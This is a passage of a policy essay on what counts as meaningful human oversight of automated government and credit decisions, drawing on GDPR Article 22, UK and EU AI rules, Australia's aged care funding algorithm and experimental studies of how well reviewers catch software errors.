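Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The person can then usually ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), quotes European guidance that whoever reviews the decision must have "the appropriate authority and capability to change" it.

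In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union applied Article 22 to SCHUFA, a German credit agency that doesn't lend money. SCHUFA scores how likely people are to repay and supplies the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had scored her. It gave her the score and a general outline of its methods, but withheld the details and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

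The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to give someone a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. The judges were also worried that applicants would lack protection if only the refusal counted as a decision. The lender would have to explain a calculation it didn't have, while SCHUFA, which had made the calculation, would owe the applicant no explanation under these rules.

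Under the ruling, the score's influence on the outcome matters more than who signs the refusal letter. But the ruling doesn't specify how strong that influence must be, and the rate at which staff agree with the score isn't enough to show whether it is strong enough. Two lenders might each refuse 95 of every 100 low-scoring applicants, one because its staff read each file and usually agree with the score, the other because its staff never open the files.

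### Britain's test since February 2026

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has since replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively. They generally allow automated decisions with safeguards, whereas the old article prohibited them with exceptions.

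Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Article 22B restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Article 22C requires safeguards, including information about the decision and a chance to contest it. Article 22D lets a minister make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. A parallel rule for police and other law enforcement bodies, in the Data Protection Act under *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), uses the same test of involvement but covers only decisions with adverse effects.

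The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), part of its 31 March draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), explains the test in more detail. The consultation closed on 29 May, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*, but in June the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) still described the text as a draft. The details are therefore best read as the regulator's provisional view.

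Suppose a council uses software to assess whether families qualify for emergency housing, and a housing officer handles each result. Under the draft, the officer must review the result before the council applies it to the family, while it can still be changed. The software's designers don't count, because they finished their work long before the family applied, and neither does someone who only enters the family's details.

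The officer also needs enough training to understand the software's logic, limitations and risks, and must consider the data and factors behind the result. If the screen shows only "41 points: not eligible", even an experienced officer may have no way to tell that the software counted an adult son who moved out last year. The officer must have the discretion and authority to change the outcome. An officer who spots the mistake but can only add a note to the file doesn't meet this condition.

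Finally, the officer has to use that authority in each case, even if they end up agreeing with the software. The ICO gives the example of a manager who reviews attendance data from an automated clock before deciding to warn an employee. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions still have no human involvement. An officer who handles 300 cases in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has 90 seconds for each, which might be enough to confirm a date of birth but not to understand a family's circumstances. The ICO wants organisations to record how the person took part.

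Most of this is not new. In 2019 the ICO told organisations that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation and needed the authority and competence to go against it. But the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence of inconsistent implementation. Organisations have a reason to overstate their reviewers' role, because a decision with meaningful human involvement falls outside the safeguards in Article 22C.

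The draft contains one potentially large exception. If a business decides in advance which payment cards it accepts, a program that rejects the others only applies a human's decision, whereas a program that evaluates a person's letting history and behaviour to decide whether they may rent a property makes its own decision. Many government programs fall between these examples and are harder to classify, because they apply human-written rules to a large number of facts about a person.

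### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in a particular case, and stop the system.

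Even if a provider meets these requirements by building a good override button, an agency could tell its staff never to press it. Article 26 addresses this by requiring the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A second person who simply accepts the first person's answer hasn't verified the match separately. However, EU or national law can set aside the two-person requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, the areas where governments have the most reason to use the technology.

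Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, including remote biometric identification and decisions on public benefits. It applies from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A government could therefore automate a benefit decision with a fixed formula without being subject to Article 14, though Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply. An applicant can find the formula as hard to challenge as a machine-learning model.

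### Who decides in Australian aged care

Australia's Support at Home program pays for services such as nursing and cleaning for older people living at home. It has eight levels of ongoing funding, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. A person placed one level too low can lose between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

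An assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, using whichever of 11 clinically validated tests are relevant. An algorithm then sets the funding level based on what the person can do, how well their needs are already being met, and "compounding factors" that make the case more complex. HelloCare (2025) reports that the health department insists this is a rule-based process and not AI.

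The Federal Register of Legislation's *Aged Care Act 2024* (2024) separates the approval of services (section 65) from the classification decision on the level of funding (section 78). *Assessment delegates*, who hold delegated powers under the Act, approve the services. It is less clear who makes the classification decision. An official wrote in an internal email of 14 October 2025, included in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), that assessment delegates would make it in practice, based on what the assessor had recorded.

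But the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement on automated administration actions* (2025), a notice the Act requires, lists these decisions as automated for ongoing home support. It says that classification decisions for ongoing residential care are also automated and that delegates make only the remaining classification decisions.

Who made the decision affects how a person can challenge it. If a delegate made it, the person might argue that the delegate fettered their discretion by always following the algorithm. If a program made it under the Act's version of a deeming clause, the argument would have to be about the data or the rules. The department's reading of the rules would defeat the first argument, because on that reading the rules prescribe the level so tightly that the delegate has no discretion.

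HelloCare reports that guidance from May 2025 let assessors accept or adjust the tool's results. But when the new Act took effect on 1 November 2025, the department limited overrides to residential care and certain short-term programs, such as end-of-life care. For ongoing home support, the department said in its talking points that the assessor "must" accept the outcome. The same rule applied to Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, although the department encouraged assessors to use culturally appropriate tests.

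The software still had an override button. If an assessor used it, the system would prompt them for a reason. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise improper ones with the assessor's organisation as part of managing its contract. An assessor could therefore be able to enter a different result without having the authority to do so.

According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Guide to Aged Care Law*, the System Governor, the head of the department, is responsible for the automated decisions and can override one that "isn't correct". Senior officials can exercise powers over automation as delegates. But if the rules prescribe level 3 for a certain set of answers, level 3 is arguably the correct decision even when the assessor thinks it will leave the person unsafe. On that reading, the System Governor could override a decision caused by a data error or a software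 fault, but not one caused by a bad rule.

An older person can ask the department to reconsider a classification within 28 days of receiving notice. Hindustan Times reported in April 2026 that about 800 people had done so, though people often didn't know what had produced their result. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that requests had risen almost sixfold by about July. These figures show growing dissatisfaction but don't measure the error rate. Some people may challenge a correct result, and others may be too ill or tired to appeal a wrong one.

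### A decision-maker on paper

The elements in the ICO's draft are useful for assessing the human role in the Australian program, even though British data protection law doesn't apply to it.

| Element | Position of assessors and delegates for ongoing home support |
|---|---|
| **Timing** | The assessor takes part before the classification, but mainly by collecting the information |
| **Competence** | The role requires clinical skill, but understanding a person's needs is different from understanding the algorithm |
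| **Information** | The assessor has met the person and may know things that the form does not record |
| **Authority** | Neither the assessor nor the delegate may replace the funding level |
| **Actual use** | Neither can weigh the result against the person's needs and choose another |

Lack of authority is enough to fail the test, however good the assessor is. Suppose an assessor visits a man who manages well because his daughter, who is moving abroad next month, cooks for him and helps him wash. The algorithm gives him level 3 based on how well his needs are met now. The assessor is sure that he will need level 4, but if the form has no place for the daughter's plans, the assessor can only accept the result and tell him how to ask for a review.

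The department's best reply is that assessors exercise judgement before the algorithm runs. In February 2026 the aged care minister, Sam Rae, told Parliament that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" but relies on it (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). This is a fair point, because deciding whether someone needs "some help" or "a lot of help" to wash takes much more skill than data entry and may change the result.

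Even so, the assessor judges the parts but has no say over how the algorithm combines them. SCHUFA's scores also depended on information people had supplied, but that did not make the scores human decisions. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that Monique Ryan, an independent MP, complained that the department blamed assessors for inappropriate results. Assessors can reasonably answer for what they record, but it is harder to hold them responsible for a funding level they believed was wrong and had to accept.

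The department could also argue, as with payment cards, that the program might only be applying a human's decision because the government chose the criteria. But the aged care algorithm seems closer to the ICO's rental property example, because it evaluates many facts about a person's health and daily life. One of its three layers also uses regression equations, which are formulas fitted to data. The published rules did not include these equations, an omission acknowledged in an internal email in October 2025.

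None of this makes the program unlawful. The Australian Act allows automation, and even the British rules would allow a similar program if a law authorised it, the government met the conditions for using health data, and people had the required safeguards. But the government can't properly rely on the assessor as the human decision-maker. If a program decides, people's protection has to come from good rules, a clear explanation and a review that can change the result.

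### The case for barring override

Suppose two women have the same difficulty walking and the same help at home. One woman's assessor raises every borderline case by a level, and the other's follows the tool. If assessors can override the tool's result, the first woman gets thousands of dollars more a year because of who happened to assess her. The department says its approach gives people with similar characteristics and needs the same funding.

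Overrides can also affect people other than the one being assessed. Over 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. If the budget is fixed and assessors mostly move people up, others may wait longer. An assessor facing a frightened family will struggle to give much weight to a stranger in the queue, and a firm rule protects the assessor from that pressure.

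These are serious reasons for limiting discretion, but the algorithm makes results consistent only if assessors record similar needs in similar ways. A ban on overriding the result might encourage some assessors to change the answers they enter. An assessor who thinks a person needs level 4 could get that result by describing a moderate difficulty as severe. The department would find this harder to detect than an override with a written reason.

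Equal treatment also depends on which differences the algorithm takes into account. Two people with identical scores may both get level 3, although one lives next to a hospital and the other on a remote farm. If distance affects the cost of care but isn't included in the calculation, the equal result is unfair to the second person.

Overrides improve accuracy only if assessors correct more results than they make wrong. Suppose the algorithm puts 900 of 1,000 people at the right level and assessors override 120 results. If they correct 80 mistakes and make 40 correct results wrong, the number of wrong results falls from 100 to 60. If they correct only 40 and make 80 wrong, it rises to 140. Experiments on how well reviewers catch a system's errors give some idea of which outcome is more likely, but the department would need to test its own assessors.

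It had a chance to do so before November 2025. The department points out that it built the algorithm on data from more than 22,000 assessments, most of them from a three-month trial that began in April 2023. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the trial data for the department. In a report the department later released, Taylor Fry said it was prudent to run such a system for a while without letting it determine funding. It also said it had not examined whether the system worked well enough to remove the human decision-maker.

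In the first half of the trial, few assessors used the cognition tests, including one designed for Indigenous people, until the department reminded them. The department suggests that assessors rely on culturally appropriate tests, but this is less reassuring given that low use, since an assessor may not override the algorithm if it handles the results badly.

The way the designers set the levels is also a concern. According to Hindustan Times, the best method would be to record what care people received and whether it worked. Experts instead used people's assessment answers to estimate how much support they would need. The article raises the possibility that the algorithm systematically sets funding lower than the experts would have chosen. Barring overrides would leave such an error in place for everyone.

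### The Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found in a report of 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that he thought officials had not understood important parts of the law they had designed, and perhaps still did not. The conflicting accounts of who makes the classification decision fit that criticism.

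Anderson did not measure whether the algorithm's results were clinically accurate or how often they were wrong. Orange City Life reports that many outcomes were inappropriate, but can't establish how common they were. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* reports one family's complaint that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease and great needs, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. Her case shows how serious the consequences can be when a second algorithm sets a person's priority, but it doesn't establish whether that algorithm usually sets priorities correctly.

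The findings about oversight are stronger because they don't depend on an error rate. Anderson found that the public could not tell how the tool turned answers into results. He also found that the department had failed to comply with the Robodebt commission's recommendations on openness and on an independent body to audit automated decisions. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but he said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result. He noted that the trials and consultations the department cited involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

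UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which summarises The Guardian's coverage, adds that the department had not verified whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications. This weakens both sides' arguments, because any assessors who lack the right skills may be giving the algorithm poor information, and letting them override it could make some results worse.

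Anderson's ten recommendations included better explanations, stronger audits and an independent clinical evaluation. He also recommended that the law let assessment delegates substitute their own decision if a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The first ground is reasonably narrow and requires clinical reasons. The second could be very wide, because more funding is in almost everyone's interests. Parliament would probably have to define it closely to keep overrides from becoming routine. It could also require delegates to give written reasons and the department to check a random sample of overrides, both upward and downward.

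### The government's alternative

EconoTimes reports that the department only "noted" the recommendation on substitution and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. In July the government had announced a procedure that lets assessors refer to the department any results they think are wrong, but Anderson doubted that it was enough. On 16 October the government announced another review route, for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of how the system sets funding and priority, due to report in the first half of 2027.

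By July, a bill to restore human oversight was before the Senate. In November, a Senate committee issued an interim report with 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms. Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) also reports the call for an override. HeadTopics reports that Rae's reply was mostly about the growth of the aged care budget and providers' limited capacity to deliver services. Those problems are real, but a larger budget does not correct a level that is wrong for a particular person.

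Under the British test, a review after the decision takes effect could be a good safeguard, but it would not be part of the original decision. The January route would work for the man whose daughter is moving abroad if the reviewer could speak to the assessor, depart from the prescribed level and act before the daughter left. If the reviewer could only check that the algorithm had applied the rules to the recorded answers, the man would get level 3 again.

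## How well reviewers catch the system's errors

A reviewer with full power to change a result still has to notice that it is wrong. Britain's test of meaningful involvement and the EU's AI Act both rely on competent people noticing errors often enough to protect the public.

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, lists the assumptions about human review that most often prove wrong. Lawmakers may assume that a suggestion from software doesn't influence a reviewer's judgement, or that an explanation will help the reviewer spot a mistake. They may also overlook problems in the workplace, where reviewers may not know when to intervene, may lack a usable way to do it or may fear the consequences. The EDPS also warns against using review as a safety net for a poor system,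 because an organisation that trusts its reviewers may test its software less carefully.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described part of the problem in 1983. Engineers install an automatic system because it does a job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working.

Much of the recent evidence comes from studies of doctors and caseworkers, who, like auditors and inspectors, apply expert knowledge to individual cases. But the experiments usually give them questions with a known right answer, which a regulator often doesn't have.

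### Wrong advice with a source attached

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) reports an experiment with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician first answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, they saw a language model's answer and the documents it cited, judged whether those documents supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The physicians corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

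That average gives little information about what happens when the software is wrong. In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the model's was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of them (65 per cent). They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

These groups are small, and the researchers did not assign good or bad citations at random. Some questions may have both yielded a persuasive citation and left the physician unsure from the start. Still, the difference is large, and it matters for compliance software that attaches a clause or a log entry to each draft finding. A reviewer given a citation can skip a search that might have turned up a document contradicting the finding.

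Explanations can also make reviewers less accurate when the system is wrong. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with the help of machine-learning recommendations. Their accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

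Reviewers trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult ChatGPT on six fictitious cases, and the researchers inserted serious errors into the advice given to one of two groups. That group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group that received correct advice. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial can't show how much it helped.

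### Caseworkers and benefits officials

Applying benefit rules to a person's circumstances is closer to a regulator's work. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles on California's version of food stamps. Each answered 45 difficult questions. A control group of 31 had no help, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers chose the suggestions in advance, so that some caseworkers saw suggestions that were right 53 per cent of the time and others saw only correct ones.

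The control group answered 49 per cent of the questions correctly, and the caseworkers with a chatbot averaged 70 per cent. But a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by 18 percentage points on questions that the control group got right 38 per cent of the time. The drop was largest on easy questions, where accuracy fell from 75 per cent to about 30 per cent. Only four easy questions came with a wrong suggestion, so the exact size of that drop is uncertain.

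The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. Their estimates of its accuracy barely correlated with its actual accuracy (0.04). They reported following about 70 per cent of its suggestions, and this rate did not differ significantly with the chatbot's quality. Community health workers in India did somewhat better in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025). In clear-cut cases, they followed 84.7 per cent of a chatbot's correct answers, but also 58.7 per cent of its incorrect ones.

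Reviewers also reject correct suggestions. In Los Angeles, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still answered only 65 per cent of the hard questions correctly. Those whose chatbots were right at least 96 per cent of the time scored 76 per cent overall, about 20 points lower than if they had accepted every suggestion. As software improves, more of the harm from review will come from people rejecting correct results.

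The caseworkers in the experiment probably did worse than officials would in practice. The researchers asked them not to look anything up, and many were unfamiliar with the material. They also advise applicants and don't decide claims. Thirty-seven per cent failed a check on whether they were reading carefully, but busy officials may be no more attentive.

Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, worked with eight officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. The officials drafted follow-up questions for claimants and employers on past cases, with a language model's help in some weeks and without it in others. Quality reviewers then compared the 788 drafts without knowing how the officials had produced them. All eight officials called the model useful, but it did not improve quality overall, and the average saving of four seconds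 per case could easily be due to chance.

This trial shows how an agency could misjudge a tool, although it did not measure how well the officials caught errors. The reviewers preferred the model's own drafts to the questions Colorado had actually sent in 54 per cent of comparisons, and preferred the old questions in 31 per cent. They also preferred what the officials wrote unaided during the trial to the old questions, by 56 per cent to 26 per cent. Without a control group, Colorado might have credited the model with an improvement that came from careful officials working without a backlog.

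### Reviewers who know something the software does not

Specialists who review accurate software in their own field can do much better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists examined lung samples with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 of those 120 (10%) met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error. However, the pathologists might have got some of the other 108 wrong by themselves.

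Another pathology experiment was less encouraging. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, saw an AI's estimate and could then revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved across an important threshold to agree with the AI, correcting a mistake in 29 and making a new one in 38. The paper therefore puts automation bias at about 7 per cent (38 of 560). Because the 560 include assessments where the AI was right, an expert's chance of accepting a wrong estimate must have been higher.

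Experience helps reviewers catch a system's errors. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that a wrong suggestion cut accuracy from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced. A product that was wrong so often would probably not stay in use for long, so the figures show what can happen rather than what is typical in ordinary practice.

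The best case for human review comes from a field trial in child protection. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied teams of about five social workers in an American county who decided which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a randomly chosen part of the sample of 4,681 children, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the child was to end up in foster care. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower among those children than in the control group, even though the teams did not investigate more families overall.

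The teams departed from the score ranking when choosing which children to investigate. The score used past records, while the teams also had the new allegation and could consider whether a visit would help. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They calculated this rather than testing it because letting the algorithm decide was not legally or practically possible.

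Comparing such different studies is risky, but they suggest that reviewers catch errors best when they know something the software doesn't take into account. The social workers had such knowledge, but a caseworker who would have got the question wrong without the software did not. An officer who has visited a food plant is better placed to question a draft finding than one who has read only the file given to the model.

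### Overriding for the wrong reasons

Extra knowledge helps only if reviewers use it properly. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would correct software that discriminates. The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany, and each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers or decided how much of a loan to repay, so the researchers knew how well each had performed.

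One group of professionals had no AI. Another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. A shorter account of the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, adds that the researchers told the third group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

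The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, which was discriminatory. Without AI, they tended to favour women. With the fair AI they no longer did, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women.

Even when the AI's advice clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, though most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues call this *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to take a program's advice. The professionals often overrode the fair AI to choose the kind of applicant they already preferred. A biased tool can therefore change the overall pattern of decisions even when reviewers often disagree with it, and a high override rate does not prove that oversight is good.

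Only a few euros were at stake, and adding up numbers is not much like a job. The follow-up interviews are useful, although only 13 people took part. The interviewees put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system.

Earlier work had suggested that people choose which advice to follow. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, two with citizens and one with civil servants. They found no general automation bias, because participants overrode the algorithm when other evidence contradicted it and trusted it no more than a human expert. But citizens were more likely to follow advice when it matched an ethnic stereotype, a pattern the researchers call *selective adherence*. The civil servants did not show this pattern, but they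 took part soon after a scandal over discriminatory software in Dutch childcare benefits, which may have made them more careful.

An agency can reduce automation bias by getting reviewers to look at the evidence. Selective adherence is harder to correct this way, because prejudiced reviewers may look at the evidence and see what they expected. Instead, the agency has to compare outcomes across groups of people, which no reviewer can do from a single file.

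In 2022 the American scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask, and that the policies can make flawed systems look legitimate. He proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The Los Angeles experiment supports his pessimism, but the child protection trial, which is the kind of evidence he wanted agencies to produce, does not.

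### What an override rate can reveal

Most agencies already know how often their reviewers change the software's result. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined how much help they could get. Advisers could change a profile but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to the Polish digital-rights group Panoptykon.

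The EDPS attributes the advisers' lack of intervention to heavy workloads, poor training and unclear guidelines. Some local managers also discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Confidence in the program was not the reason. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites an official evaluation in which 44 per cent of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed.

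Spanish police followed VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases, according to an external audit cited by the EDPS. That rate alone doesn't measure how well officers caught the system's errors, because officers who changed exactly the 5 per cent of results that were wrong would produce the same rate as officers who changed 5 per cent at random.

An agency needs to know whether the results are right and whether the reviewers are contributing anything. To check the results, it can have experts decide a random sample of the accepted cases again without seeing the software's answer. If the experts find few errors, the results are good, but the software may be accurate enough that the reviewers add nothing. To test the reviewers, the agency has to see what they do with results it knows are wrong.

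Chanda and colleagues use two rates to separate justified agreement from deference: how often people who were wrong at first adopt correct advice, and how often people who were right at first resist incorrect advice. Both rates were about 64 per cent among their physicians, and a perfect reviewer would score 100 per cent on each. An agency can calculate these rates only if it records the reviewer's first opinion and later establishes the right answer.

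Computer logs take less work to collect, but they are better evidence that a review didn't happen than that it did. A reviewer who approved a 40-page file in six seconds without opening it didn't review it, but one who kept the file open for 20 minutes may have been on the phone.

### What the remedies cost

Having reviewers judge a case before they see the system's output is the remedy with the most direct evidence, but that evidence is mixed. The dermatologists and the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* all answered first, and many still abandoned a correct answer after seeing the system's. *AI Consilium* reports a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors improved whether they got the AI's opinion before or after forming their own, though neither order clearly beat the AI working alone.

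The main benefit of requiring reviewers to record their own opinion first is that it shows what they thought before the software could influence them. But the reviewers then have to do most of the original work, which removes much of the reason for buying the software. An agency could limit this work by requiring a first opinion only in serious cases and in a random sample of the rest.

*Seeded errors* are mistakes an organisation plants to test whether its reviewers find them. Airport security does this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable times and immediately shows the screener whether they missed one. The EDPS recommends the technique for keeping reviewers alert when real errors are rare, but gives no figure for how much the technique improves detection.

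To test reviewers with planted errors, a regulator would need staff to write realistic ones and a reliable way to remove them before a false finding reached a real business. It would also need many errors, because if a reviewer caught 14 out of 20, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 85 per cent. The detection skill airport screeners use may not transfer well to compliance review, because a knife has a recognisable shape, while the error in a compliance file may be a missing document.

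*Written reasons* are cheaper, but they can backfire. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend giving reviewers a way to justify their overrides. But if only overrides need a reason, agreeing with the software becomes the easiest way to finish a case, as with the prompt in Australia's aged care tool. An agency could also ask for reasons in a random share of acceptances. Each reason would have to cite a specific fact from the original evidence, since a language model can write a convincing general reason for any result. Gaudeul and colleagues' recommendation came from interviews and workshops, and the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not test whether written reasons improve decisions.

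Workload limits are necessary because reviewers need time to open the evidence they check, but extra time may not be enough. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not change how often experts replaced a correct judgement with the AI's wrong one, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The sample was too small to do more than describe this. The Los Angeles caseworkers spent 37 seconds on each question with a chatbot, about as long as without one, so they were not accepting its wrong answers simply to save time. An agency that halves each reviewer's caseload needs twice as many reviewers.

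According to the EDPS, a second reviewer can check the first reviewer's decision, or the two can decide without seeing each other's answers. Separate decisions protect better against one person influencing the other, but they roughly double the cost. In the child protection teams, the algorithm reduced unequal treatment more when teams were larger, which offers some support for involving more people. But the county did not assign workers to teams at random, and the teams discussed each case together, which is different from a second check.

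As in certification, the second reviewer needs to start from the original evidence, not the same AI summary. An agency that can't do this for every case could do it only for decisions that would be hard to reverse.

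## How assurance frameworks write the boundary

An agency that wants separate second reviews, tested reviewers or a working override has to write them into its rules. Many governments now publish a framework that agencies can start from, so a vague phrase in it can end up in dozens of agencies' procedures.

### Which frameworks bind, and whom

New Zealand's framework for regulators is *Responsible AI in Action*, a guide the Ministry for Regulation published in May 2026. In the United States, Vought (2025), director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget, gave agencies their instructions in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum usually known as M-25-21. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets Canada's rules, and the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive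 on Automated Decision-Making* explains which systems they cover.

Australia's federal, state and territory ministers agreed a national framework for AI assurance in June 2024, and the second version of the Australian Government's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025. Britain's AI Playbook, from February 2025, sets out ten principles for public bodies. Italy put its rule in Article 14 of a statute, Law 132/2025, published in the official journal, the Gazzetta Ufficiale, as *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025).

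| Framework | Does it bind? | Whom does it address? | Does it cover software that only follows fixed rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New Zealand guide** | No | Leaders of regulatory organisations | No; it treats simpler automation as a lower-risk alternative to AI |
| **US memorandum M-25-21** | Yes | Executive agencies, including independent regulators, but not for national security systems | No |
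| **Canadian directive** | Yes | About 97 federal institutions | Yes, if the software replaces or assists judgement |
| **Australian national framework** | No; governments apply it through their own policies | Federal, state and territory governments | Written for AI |
| **Australian federal policy** | Yes | Departments and agencies that are legally part of the Commonwealth, with some exceptions | Written for AI |
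| **UK AI Playbook** | No | Government departments and other public bodies | Written for AI |
| **Italian Article 14** | Yes | Public administrations | No, because it uses the EU AI Act's definition of AI |

Even the binding frameworks differ in how a member of the public can use them. M-25-21 does not "create rights or obligations for the public", so a company can't win a case merely by showing that an agency skipped a required test. If a Canadian department ignores the directive, the Treasury Board chooses which measures it may face under the Financial Administration Act. Italy's article is ordinary legislation, so a person who challenges an official measure can cite it in court.

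The last column matters because some of the worst failures involved simple programs. The program that penalised the Walquists followed a fixed formula, so M-25-21 would not cover it. Canada's directive excludes programs that only calculate or apply a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18. Robodebt's averaging was simple arithmetic, but it replaced an officer's judgement about what somebody had earned, so a Canadian department would have struggled to exclude it as a calculation. But the directive does not apply to Canada's tax agency, so neither M-25-21 nor the directive would cover an automatic tax penalty like the Walquists'.

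Canada's rules cover a pilot if its output contributes to decisions about real clients. In the United States, M-25-21 exempts a small, short pilot from its minimum safeguards if the agency's Chief AI Officer certifies it, although the agency must still apply those safeguards where practicable. The Canadian rule is better for the people in the pilot, since a wrong refusal harms them just as much during a pilot as after it.

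### Reserving the decision

The 2023 text of the Canadian directive sorts systems into four levels by their likely impact. At levels III and IV, where the effects may be difficult or impossible to reverse, "The final decision must be made by a human." The directive doesn't specify which human, or whether that human may disagree with the system. The rule could therefore be met by someone like the Australian aged care assessor, who has to accept the funding level an algorithm sets. The protection also depends on the department's own impact assessment, because a system at level I or II may decide without a human.

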